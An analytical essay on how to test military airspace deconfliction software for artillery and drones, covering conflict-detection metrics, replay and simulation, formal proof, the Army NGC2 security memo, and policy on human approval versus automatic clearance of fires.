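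The NASA team also distinguished between missing a conflict on one check and missing it on every check until the aircraft lost separation. Missing it every time matters more for airliners, which get many checks, while a single miss matters more for a battery, which may get only one.

The average warning time, measured from the first correct alert to the loss of separation, can hide the worst cases. In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang tested a NASA prototype for the airspace around airports and measured an average warning of 45 s. Experts had told Tang that 40 s was generally enough for controllers and pilots to respond, but in about 20% of cases the warning was shorter than 10 s.

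Testers also have to judge whether each resolution restores separation, whether the aircraft can fly it, and how much delay or new conflict it causes. Rahman and colleagues compared two ways for a drone to avoid another. One makes the smallest change of velocity that takes the drone just outside the minimum distance. The other is designed to increase the distance at the closest point. When the researchers added navigation errors, the second method prevented more losses of separation and left wider gaps, especially when the drones approached each other slowly. A test with perfect data could have favoured the first method, which disturbs the route less.

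The last measure is how the software behaves when its data fail. Testers can delay, corrupt or remove reports. When Guerreiro and colleagues delayed every position report by 15 s, the share of conflicts that the software missed on every check rose from 6.3% to 12.2%. Sometimes the correct response to bad data is to give no clearance and explain why. Agent Mallard, the British air traffic program, sends two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a controller if it cannot find a safe plan. Kent and colleagues count this fallback as a failure in their tests, even if the aircraft stay apart.

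No single measure is enough to judge how well the software detects conflicts. In one NASA run, adding errors to the aircraft's vertical speeds seemed to improve detection, because the share of conflicts missed on every check fell from 6.3% to 5.6%. The researchers suspected random variation, but the software also issued about 50% more alerts in that run, and 88% of them were false, so it may have caught some extra conflicts by luck.

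### Why most alerts can be false

Few checks contain a real conflict, so even accurate software can give mostly false alerts. For example, software might detect 99% of real conflicts and give a false alert on 1% of the checks that contain none. If 10 of 10,000 checks contain a real conflict, it will give on average 9.9 correct alerts and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts will be correct.

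The same software may look much more reliable in a test. If testers put a conflict in half of the 10,000 checks, it gives 4,950 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alerts are real. "False-alert rate" can also mean either the share of safe checks that trigger an alert or the share of alerts that are false. In the first example, these rates are 1% and 91%, and a supplier could honestly quote either.

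Overall accuracy is even less informative. A program that cleared every shot without checking anything would be extremely fast and right 99.9% of the time in the first example, but it would miss all ten conflicts.

These differences affect Tang's most striking result. He reports that about 8% of his prototype's alerts were false, against 85% for Conflict Alert, the system US controllers already used. The 8% came from simulated flights into Los Angeles, in which the experimenters created many conflicts, while the 85% came from real traffic. The extra conflicts would lower the share of false alerts even if the prototype were no better than Conflict Alert.

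Tang's replay of the same real traffic through both systems is stronger evidence. The prototype avoided Conflict Alert's false alerts, mainly because it used planned routes instead of assuming that aircraft would fly straight on. The comparison is partly circular because Tang used the prototype's own results to help decide which of the old system's alerts were false. But he also compared the predictions with the paths the aircraft actually flew, which makes the finding more credible.

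### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can calculate what a run without failures proves. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The multiplier is 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total. A division running 200 checks a day would take more than four years to complete 300,000.

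Testers can save time by concentrating on conflicts. In the earlier example, one check in 1,000 contained a conflict, so 300,000 ordinary checks would contain about 300. If testers ran only 300 checks, all containing conflicts, and the software missed none, they could conclude that it misses fewer than 1% of conflicts, or fewer than 1 in 100,000 checks overall. But the overall figure depends on how common conflicts are. If one check in 100 contained a conflict in battle, the same test would show only that the software misses a conflict in fewer than 1 in 10,000 checks.

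The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one helicopter route against one gun position 300 times gives little more evidence than running it once. The trials need to cover different routes, heights, weapons and data errors, in roughly the mix that a division would meet.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded flights are more realistic than invented ones because they include awkward turns, stepped climbs and late descents. But they contain few conflicts, since controllers resolved them at the time. Oaks (2003) argued that recorded data are essential for testing a conflict probe, and that testers can produce enough conflicts by shifting flights in time.

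Guerreiro and colleagues took a day of US traffic from March 2013 and shifted each flight by a random amount, up to an hour earlier or later. This created more than 15,000 losses of separation that had not happened in the real traffic. Because no controller had reacted to these conflicts, the team knew exactly where both aircraft would have gone without intervention.

Without the shift, if a controller turns an aircraft after the software gives an alert, nobody can be sure whether the conflict was real. For this reason, Tang holds that missed alerts are not a meaningful measure in real traffic. When there was no loss of separation, he counted an alert as valid only if a controller or pilot had acted around that time to prevent one.

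The NASA team's software predicted each aircraft's path from its current course, speed and rate of climb, and checked for conflicts once a minute. Its results varied greatly with how far ahead it was set to predict.

| Look-ahead | Share of alerts that were false | Conflicts missed on an average check | Conflicts missed on every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 minutes | 48% | 46% | 7% |
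| 20 minutes | 74% | 73% | 6% |

Looking further ahead reduced the number of conflicts that the software missed at every check, but made each prediction less reliable because aircraft turned or changed height. With the one-minute limit, the software checked each conflict only once and missed about one in seven. This case is closest to the battery's situation. Software with access to flight plans should do better. Checking more often also helped. With the 20-minute limit, checking every 15 seconds reduced the share of conflicts missed at every check to 0.4%.

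These figures do not apply directly to a battlefield. The researchers discarded more than half of the recorded tracks, including those with long gaps. They also smoothed out sensor noise and kept only flight above about 18,000 ft (5,500 m). These choices made sense for a controlled study of civil traffic, but a division's airspace is busiest at low altitude, and its data have the gaps and noise that the team removed.

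An army could record aircraft and fire missions during exercises and shift the firing times in the same way. That would produce many realistic crossings between shells and aircraft at no risk. But the recorded pilots would not react to the retimed shells, so the replay would be a much better test of detection than of how people and software resolve a conflict together.

### Simulation and its assumptions

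Simulation lets testers try cases that would be too dangerous or rare to fly. Testers also choose how difficult the cases are, and the difficulty is sometimes unrealistic. Pelegrín and Cerulli describe a common test in which aircraft start around a circle and all fly towards its centre. With ten aircraft at the same speed, all 45 pairs come into conflict at once. This test is useful for finding a program's limit, but it is a poor way to estimate performance in ordinary traffic. Other researchers generated traffic at random without a common set of cases, so their results were hard to compare. Pelegrín and Cerulli's generator lets users set the number of conflicts in a case and run different programs on the same case.

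Kent and colleagues plan a broader examination for Mallard, based on the training course for human controllers in Britain. Each exercise covers about half an hour of simulated traffic. Instructors will assess separation, planning, handovers to neighbouring sectors and whether Mallard's instructions make sense to controllers. They will also compare its solutions with those of people given the same traffic. So far Mallard has attempted only a small part of the course.

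The researchers test Mallard's plans in BluebirdDT, the same simulator Mallard uses to choose them. If the simulator makes aircraft climb too quickly, Mallard may choose a plan that depends on the mistake, and the plan will still pass the test. A military programme could easily have the same weakness. A second, independently written simulator would help expose errors in the first.

Simple demonstrations leave out much more. Gerasch explains that the MITRE prototype from 2000 ran on a database built from a single, unchanging air tasking order. It could show that comparing routes was feasible, but not whether the software would handle an order that changed a dozen times a day.

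### Formal proof and civil certification

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has some property for every input its assumptions allow, including inputs that no tester tried. For example, testers might not try a corridor so narrow that JASMAD's check for shells could skip over it between two tested points.

The shell in the worked example never flies faster than about 390 m/s. If the software tests points one second apart, the shell is always within half a second of a tested point, and therefore within 195 m of it. If the software also extends every zone by 195 m in all directions and lengthens its active period by half a second at each end, any shell that enters the original zone must have a tested point inside the larger one. The software then cannot miss the shell, whatever the zone's shape, but it will give some extra false alerts.

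The guarantee depends on the assumptions. If the crew loads more propellant and the shell leaves at 550 m/s, the margin has to grow to 275 m. The proof also does not help if the software has the wrong position for the gun or never received the zone.

Civil researchers have applied such methods to more complex programs. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a detection algorithm can be correct for any path, within a stated approximation error. In 2015, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University studied ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-warning system on airliners. The team proved which climb and descent instructions would keep two aircraft apart in a simplified model of flight. It then compared these with the instructions ACAS X actually gave and found cases where the system's instructions did not guarantee safety.

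Certification adds rules about how developers write and test software. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for software on board civil aircraft, developers need more evidence where a failure could do more harm. For the most critical software, they must trace each requirement to code and tests and show that the tests exercised every condition that can change a decision. A supplement to the standard allows formal proof to replace some tests.

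An army could adopt much of this discipline. But the civil evidence for a conflict probe comes from aircraft that mostly report their positions, follow instructions and fly known routes, under separation rules that rarely change. A helicopter under fire may do none of these things. Certification can also take years, while a division may need to add a new type of drone to its software within weeks.

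### Live exercises and running beside the staff

Live exercises reveal problems that simulations leave out, such as failing radios, tired staff and mistyped coordinates. But they provide few trials, and their safety rules prevent the events of most interest, such as firing a live shell towards a crewed helicopter to see whether the software warns of a conflict. Exercise staff therefore mix live aircraft with simulated shells, so the results still depend partly on a simulator.

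Another method is to run the software alongside the existing process. Testers give it the same requests as the staff and compare the answers. This uses real data and is safe because the staff still make the decisions. But somebody has to find out which answer was right when they differ, and matching answers can both be wrong if the software and the staff relied on the same faulty track.

The FAA gradually introduced its conflict probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool. It installed the tool at its Indianapolis centre in January 1996 to gain operational experience and work out what a full system would need, according to *Air Traffic Control*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO analysed assessments by the FAA and by MITRE, which had developed the tool, but did not independently verify the performance data. The published error rates therefore came from organisations with a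 stake in the result, even though this was a fairly open civil programme.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network (NGC2) has been tested in a comparison of this kind. Its main contractor, Anduril, said that soldiers at Fort Carson fired 26 live howitzer missions using the Artillery Execution Suite beside crews with older equipment. One team struggled with delays while the other fired "in seconds", the company said in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025). Even if all 26 missions were free of errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 11%. The comparison also tested firing, so it provides little evidence about clearing the airspace.

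In an Army exercise, the time needed to get an answer reportedly fell from 45 minutes to less than five with the Realtime Airspace Management Suite. A result like this shows at most that those staff got answers sooner with that traffic and a working network. It does not show whether the answers were right, whether another division would do as well, or whether the gain would persist under jamming.

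A better trial would give the old and new systems the same requests, with known conflicts hidden among them. Testers would vary which system was used first so that practice did not favour either one, and measure the time to a correct answer as well as the time to any answer. Large exercises are rarely this controlled. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that soldiers tried more than 90 technologies at Capstone 6, where the division used the suite. Troops generally found the network's live location tracking useful, but with so many new tools in use, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

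### Learned components, updates and allied data

A learned policy is difficult to test because nobody can read its rules and work out from one case how it will behave in similar ones. A neural network that avoids other aircraft in nearly all simulated encounters might still fail in a small group of situations that the simulation rarely produced. Testers need encounters that developers did not use for training. If developers keep adjusting the network to fix its failures on the same test, the test gradually becomes part of the training and its results make the network look more reliable than it is.

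If conventional software checks each route the network suggests, testers can test the checker with proofs and many trials, because it is simpler than the network. They still have to measure how often the checker rejects the network's routes, because rejections can delay the battery.

Frequent updates weaken evidence from earlier tests. The U.S. Army describes a series of exercises since September 2025 during which soldiers' feedback led to improvements. Such changes can make software more useful, but they also mean that different exercises test different versions. If an update changes how the software predicts a shell's path, error-free trials from before the update are weaker evidence that the new version works.

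Developers can rerun a stored set of cases after each change. At a tenth of a second each, 300,000 cases would take one computer about eight hours. If they all pass, the change did not break those cases, but a new weapon or drone needs new cases. Changes to maps, firing data or another system's message format can cause failures even when the conflict detection code stays the same.

The statistics also become less reliable when an enemy interferes. Rahman and colleagues and the NASA team both modelled sensor errors as random noise, equally likely in either direction. An enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can shift every drone's reported position in the same direction at the same moment. The enemy can also search for a rare fault and trigger it deliberately, so a fault that would appear once in a million ordinary checks could appear every day. Testing therefore needs both random trials and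 specialists who try to deceive the software.

Coalition operations increase the number of connections between systems that need testing. Five national systems form ten pairs, and a change to one system affects four of those pairs. Testers can send a zone with a known height and time through each connection and check that it arrives unchanged. They also need cases where an ally withholds a secret route. The software cannot detect a conflict with a route it doesn't have, so the test should show whether staff can tell that its picture of the airspace is incomplete.

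### Security findings on the Army prototype

Deconfliction software can pass all its own tests and still be unsafe on an insecure network. The Realtime Airspace Management Suite runs within NGC2. In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated an early NGC2 prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo.

According to BNN Bloomberg, the memo warned that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could likely gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

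In airspace control, an intruder could move a track or delete a zone. The software, working correctly on the altered data, would then report that a dangerous shot was clear. Without a log, investigators might never learn why. The published parts of the memo do not mention any actual tampering with airspace data.

Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli also saw a "rush" to add features without proper oversight. The Army replied that it had since reduced several of the risks. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot. Palantir, which supplies part of the network, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

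The replies are plausible, because early prototypes often have such faults and security reviews exist to find them. The Army's later procedures also address some of the complaints. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering use. Cybersecurity teams also scanned software continuously, and Army Cyber Command had assessed the network's defences alongside the tests. The Army does not appear to have published a repeat of the 2025 assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk remains. Code scans are also unlikely to find a conflict detector that confuses two height references, because the fault is in how the software interprets data, not in its security.

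Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer, the first major contract after the prototype stage. The Army made this choice a month before the Capstone 6 exercise, so it could not have used the results. An Army leader defended the pace by saying that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". Delay does lead to deaths if soldiers have to wait 45 minutes for artillery, but that is a better argument for early use with close checks than for skipping the checks.

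### Test rules and independent testers

General rules for military AI require testing but leave most of the details to each programme. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic operational tests, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The directive may not cover software that only advises airspace staff, but software that could let a gun fire or stop it from firing would come much closer to being covered. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems more broadly.

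The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, sets requirements for dependable AI throughout a system's life. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits allies to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI for defined uses, and relies on existing NATO and national procedures for certification. Neither document sets a maximum rate of missed conflicts for airspace software, so each programme has to choose its own limit, and commanders need to know what it is.

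The United States has also reduced its capacity for independent checks. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The office oversees tests of major programmes from outside the services that buy them. The Army's own testers can still run demanding trials, but fewer people outside the Army can now examine the records behind a claim such as a drop from 45 minutes to five.

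## What human control of deconfliction means

Even if tests showed that the software rarely missed a conflict, an army would still have to decide who acts on its answer. Officials often say that a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop", but neither phrase specifies what the person does, how long they have, or what happens if they do nothing. The last point matters a great deal in clearing fires, because command post staff will sometimes be on the telephone when a request arrives.

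### Four arrangements for one fire request

Suppose the battery from the earlier examples asks for clearance a minute before it is ready to fire. The software finds that the drone will be in the shell's way, 1.5 km from the gun, and proposes that the drone fly a two-minute circle. At 40 m/s, that circle has a radius of about 760 m. To keep its 300 m margin from the line of fire, the drone has to start turning at least 1,060 m short of it, which means within about 39 s of the request. If the drone turns any later, the battery has to wait for both the drone and the jet that follows, and fires 38 s late.

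Under human approval, the software shows the conflict and the proposed circle to an officer in the division's air-ground cell. The drone's operator and the battery receive instructions only after the officer has checked what the drone is doing and agreed. The officer can use only part of the 39 s, because the operator also needs time to receive the message and act. If the officer does not answer, the drone flies on and the battery does not fire.

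Under human supervision, the software acts unless a person stops it. It might show the officer the same proposal with a ten-second countdown, then send the instructions. An officer who thinks the drone's work matters more can press a button to stop them. If the officer is distracted and does nothing, the drone turns and the guns get their clearance. The screen and software may be identical under human approval, but the guns would not get clearance until the officer agreed.

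When the software acts automatically within limits set beforehand, nobody considers this request. That morning, the commander may have ruled that until 18:00 the software can clear howitzer fire for troops in contact and delay the division's own reconnaissance drones by up to three minutes. The commander may also have set a 300 m margin for drones whose position reports are less than 5 s old, and forbidden the software to delay any crewed aircraft. The battery's request falls within these limits, so the software sends the instructions at once. A request outside them goes to a person for approval.

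In review afterwards, people examine the records to find out how close the shell came to the drone and what the drone missed while it circled. They can then tighten the limits for the next day. Review can be combined with any of the other arrangements, but if it were the only form of control, nobody could stop a bad clearance.

Review also requires someone to monitor the software after it enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten US military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, but the finding is worrying for any plan that relies on review.

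### Calculation and judgement

A single clearance involves several decisions, and a division can use a different arrangement for each. A decision is a calculation if two people with the same data and rule must reach the same answer, and a judgement if they could disagree without either being mistaken.

| Decision | In the battery's request | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the conflict | Will the shell come within 300 m of the drone? | Calculation |
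| Setting margins | Should the distance be 300 m or 1 km? | Both |
| Ranking users | Should the drone or the infantry wait? | Judgement |
| Accepting residual risk | Is the remaining chance of hitting the drone low enough? | Judgement |
| Releasing the weapon | Should the battery attack this target now? | Judgement |
| Stopping it | Has anything changed that should halt the attack? | Both |

Working out whether the paths of aircraft or weapons conflict is almost entirely calculation. But a person has to decide which data to trust when a radar and a drone's own broadcast disagree, either case by case or by choosing a rule for software to apply.

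Setting a separation margin takes both technical analysis and a commander's judgment. Tests might show that the software misses one conflict in 1,000 with a 300 m margin and one in 100,000 with a 1 km margin. An analyst can work out how much extra waiting the larger margin causes, but a commander has to decide whether the lower miss rate is worth it, because tests cannot settle that.

Once people have used their judgement to choose the priority weights that rank the users, applying those weights is a calculation. People can turn many of the other judgements into rules in the same way. The dispute over automatic clearance is therefore largely about whether a rule written hours earlier is good enough to decide whether a shot should be cleared.

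Residual risk is the risk that remains after staff have separated the traffic as well as they can. Software can estimate this risk, but someone with the authority to accept it must do so. The U.S. Air Force gives planners the commanders' guidance on acceptable airspace risk in the air operations directive. An airspace officer who clears a shot within that guidance is relying on a more senior person's decision to accept the risk.

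Whoever releases the weapon has to consider whether the target is lawful and whether civilians are nearby. The airspace control authority has no power to approve or forbid combat operations. Software working on its behalf should not gain that power by accident, so a clearance should permit a person to fire but not order them to.

Supervision gives a person control only while the weapon can still be stopped, and how long that lasts depends on the weapon. Software can detect that a helicopter has left its route, but someone may still have to decide whether the danger justifies cutting off fire that is protecting troops. If an artillery battery is firing ten rounds 15 s apart and an officer calls a halt 40 s after the first, the battery has already fired three and the order stops the other seven. An operator may be able to call off a loitering munition, but then needs somewhere safe to send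 it.

### The argument for automatic clearance

The argument has three premises:

1. In heavy fighting, requests arrive faster than people can check them.
2. Checking for conflicts is geometry, which software does better than people.
3. Delay costs lives.

Its conclusion is that software should clear fires without waiting for a person.

The tempo premise is stronger than it first appears, because long queues form even before staff reach their limit. An officer who takes an average of two minutes to check a request can handle 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of 24 an hour, and checking times also vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from request to answer of 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or ten minutes. At 28 requests an hour, the average is 30 minutes.

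American targeting doctrine contains a broader version of this premise. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns choosing targets, which is harder to automate than separating friendly traffic, and its claim about speed is a forecast.

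The best objection is that commanders can reduce the queue without giving up approval. They can add officers or plan air routes away from the guns, as the 1st Armored Division did. They can also have the software send officers only the requests that have a conflict. If one request in ten has a conflict, the officer in the example receives 2.4 an hour instead of 24, and the average wait falls to just over two minutes.

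But sorting the requests means nobody approves the other nine. Planned zones have a similar effect, since a commander accepts them for many shots at once. The objection shows that people need not handle every request, so it supports automatic clearance more than it weakens it.

Deconfliction can be treated as a geometry problem only if the data are good. A shell's predicted path may be exact while a drone's reported position is half a minute old. An officer may also have information the software lacks, such as that the drone's operator has not answered the radio for ten minutes. Staff can turn some of this knowledge into rules, for example by having the software treat a silent operator as unable to move the drone. They can also bar the software from clearing fire near a particular aircraft. These measures are reasonable, but they rely on someone having time to enter the information.

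"Better than people" is also a comparison, and neither DARPA nor the US Army has published the error rates to support it.

A critic of the delay premise can point out that a wrong clearance also kills people, and that many fire missions are not urgent. The reply is to compare the deaths from each. Suppose, using invented figures, that troops under attack lose an average of 0.01 lives for each minute of delay, and that approval adds 30 s. Approval then loses an average of 0.005 lives per request. If a wrong clearance would kill a helicopter crew of two, approval saves more lives than it loses only if it prevents such an accident more than once in every 400 requests. Software that needed correcting that often would hardly be fit for use. For planned fire at an empty crossroads, however, a 30 s delay may cause no deaths, and a check that prevents even one accident is worthwhile.

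The Pentagon has applied this reasoning to equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo is meant to get equipment to units faster and does not change the rules for using it. A similar rule would suit clearance of fires, because a decision to block urgent fire can also kill people.

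Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that someone with authority has already ranked the users and accepted the remaining risk. The argument is therefore a good one for automatic action within a commander's limits, but not for letting software choose those limits.

### The argument for human approval

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Clearance is a step in the use of force.
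2. Responsibility for force requires a person who judged.
3. A person can catch the software's errors.

It concludes that a person should approve every clearance.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that a person has already chosen the target and decided to attack it, and the clearance software only checks the route. Supporters of approval can reply that the guns will not fire without clearance, and that a wrong answer may kill a friendly crew. This is true, but being a necessary step isn't enough to require approval. The guns also need firing data and a weather report, and nobody asks an officer to approve every figure in those. Clearance is different because it may involve a judgement about whose life to risk.

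Philosophers have long discussed the responsibility premise. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that neither the programmer nor the commander of a truly autonomous weapon could be that person, because neither controls what it does, and that blaming the machine would be meaningless.

Sparrow was writing about machines whose choices nobody could predict, but a commander who lets software clear fire within narrow limits has made a judgment in advance and knows roughly what the software will do. The account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) fits this case. They require a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. At least one of those people must also understand what the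 system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action.

The reply is that commanders cannot foresee everything. The limits in the example allow the software to delay a reconnaissance drone by three minutes, and the commander who set them may not have imagined that the drone would be watching over a pilot who had just been shot down. This is a strong reason to make limits narrow and short-lived, and to let a drone's owner exempt the drone from them at any time. It is a weaker reason to require an officer to approve every shot, because an officer with a few seconds to answer may not know about the pilot either, and would take the blame without having had a real chance to judge.

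The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets current US policy for AI in national security. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, with no outside regulator. Commanders are therefore responsible for mistakes, but this does not ensure that they have the error rates and records they would need to prevent them.

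The last premise, that a person can catch errors, depends on what information the person has. An officer who looks only at the software's screen sees the same misplaced drone that misled the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes this worse. An officer with a voice link to the drone's operator has an independent source and can catch an error that more computing would not reveal. Experiments can measure how often people do so under pressure. The premise supports human approval only where the approver has time and some separate information.

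So the two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They conflict most when a request is urgent and requires a judgement that nobody has made beforehand.

### Four hard cases

When the infantry's artillery support has to wait for one drone, an officer's approval adds little except delay if the drone belongs to the division and falls within the division commander's limits. If the drone belongs to special forces, those limits don't cover it, and the officer has to find its owner. Automatic clearance works here only if owners have agreed beforehand which of their drones others may move. They could mark each drone as movable or not without revealing its mission. Someone must also decide whether the software may move an unmarked drone, since a secret mission may fail if it does and the infantry must wait if it doesn't. The joint force commander should decide, because both units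 answer to that commander.

In another version of the case, a commander would rather lose the drone than delay the guns. NATO's sample matrix gives this choice to the commander who owns the drone or to a superior, so the battery's own commander may not be allowed to make it. Permission to lose the drone is also too vague for software to apply, because it doesn't set an acceptable chance of a hit. Suppose a shell destroys a drone if it passes within 2 m. If the shell is equally likely to pass anywhere through the drone's 600 m-wide box, the chance of a hit is about 1 in 29,000. If the software predicts a miss of 10 m, with a typical error of 20 m both sideways and vertically, the chance is about 1 in 230.

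A commander might accept one of these risks and refuse the other, so it makes sense to record the acceptance as a maximum probability with an end time. If friendly troops are below the drone, falling wreckage could also hit them. The drone's owner cannot accept that risk on their behalf, so the request should go to a commander responsible for both the drone and the troops.

If the data link between the officer and the software fails under human approval, the guns do not fire, which keeps aircraft safe but may be disastrous for the infantry. Losing the link is more dangerous under human supervision, because the officer can no longer send a veto and the software may treat the lack of a veto as consent. A sensible design would require a regular signal showing that the supervisor is still connected, and would withdraw the software's permission to act if the signal stopped.

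Automatic action can continue without the officer, but perhaps not for long. If the software also stops receiving the drone's position, it will need a larger margin or a return to procedural control within seconds. The U.S. Air Force wants its personnel to be able to keep operating on the commander's intent when they are cut off from decision makers. Software has only its written limits and can't apply intent to an unforeseen situation as a person can, so staff have to include the lost link in those limits.

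Incoming rockets leave the least time for human decisions. Suppose a rocket takes 20 s to reach a base, the radar needs 5 s to establish a track and the interceptor needs 8 s to reach the rocket. That leaves 7 s for everything else. If ten rockets arrive together, an officer approving each launch separately has 0.7 s for each. The officer could approve all ten at once, but would not have time to check every interceptor's path for helicopters.

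The argument for automatic action is very strong here. Someone must still decide what the software should do if a friendly helicopter with four people aboard is in the way and several hundred people are on the base. No one can weigh that properly in 7 s, so the commander has to decide beforehand, and preferably keep helicopters out of the zone. Identifying the incoming object as a rocket remains a separate task.

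Industry has drawn a more general conclusion from such cases. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, described a progression in which people begin in the decision loop and end up starting the loop from outside. His reasoning suits rockets that are seconds from impact, but a planned artillery mission leaves plenty of time for a person to check.

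### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it prohibits no particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

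The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the system selects the target. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

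The directive exempts a system from the senior review if it defends a base with people on it against urgent or massed attacks, an operator supervises it, and it engages only equipment, such as rockets. The system must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

Whether the directive covers deconfliction software depends on what the software controls. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a planning program that shows conflicts or proposes routes does not select targets or fire at them. The Realtime Airspace Management Suite, as the Army describes it, is therefore probably outside the directive.

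Software linked directly to the guns, as Arrol proposes, is a harder case. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that automate the "timing of when to fire" at a target chosen by an operator, which is close to what such a link would do. But the directive also excludes unguided munitions, and an ordinary howitzer shell is one. Lawyers could argue over whether this exclusion extends to the gun and its software. The exclusion would not apply to a guided rocket, so an automatic clearance link would probably bring the software within the directive. The software would not need senior review as long as a person selected each target.

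The review of an autonomous weapon can also cover deconfliction. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the design and its planned use account for risks to "non-targets". A friendly helicopter in a missile's path is a non-target, so the reviewers have grounds to ask how the weapon avoids it.

The text may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, the White House ordered an update by 3 September and yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

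Two proposals for updating the directive could affect deconfliction. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and calls for tighter definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a broader change. They want the directive to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and they list airspace deconfliction among that software's functions.

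Bondar and Mande's proposed definition still depends on selecting and engaging targets, so it would exclude pure deconfliction. Elsewhere they would include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a program that clears artillery fire. This broader wording would bring more scrutiny to automatic clearance, but it could also require three senior officials to review a tool that only keeps drones away from helicopters. A definition based on whether the software can release a weapon would therefore be more practical.

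### British and NATO policy and the law of war

The British government also avoids a single rule for every weapon. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposes systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life, but it does not insist on real-time supervision in every case. It gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. This policy would allow automatic clearance within limits, provided that someone remained clearly responsible for those limits. JSP 936 requires defence teams to assign responsibility for an AI system throughout its life.

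NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits allies to clear human responsibility and to being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles do not specify whether a person must approve each clearance. An ally could encode the permissions from NATO's sample matrix in software, but a programmer who changed them would be changing a command decision.

The law of war imposes a separate duty of precaution. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

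This duty protects civilians, so it applies if an airliner or an aid flight could be in the shell's path, or if wreckage could fall on a town. It does not govern how much risk an army may impose on its own drone or helicopter crew. The duty gives some support to both sides of the argument about approval. If software would spot an airliner that staff might miss, using it may be a feasible precaution. If an officer has time to call civil controllers and the software has no civil data, the call may also be a feasible precaution. The duty to suspend an attack is also a reason to keep a working way to stop the guns between rounds.

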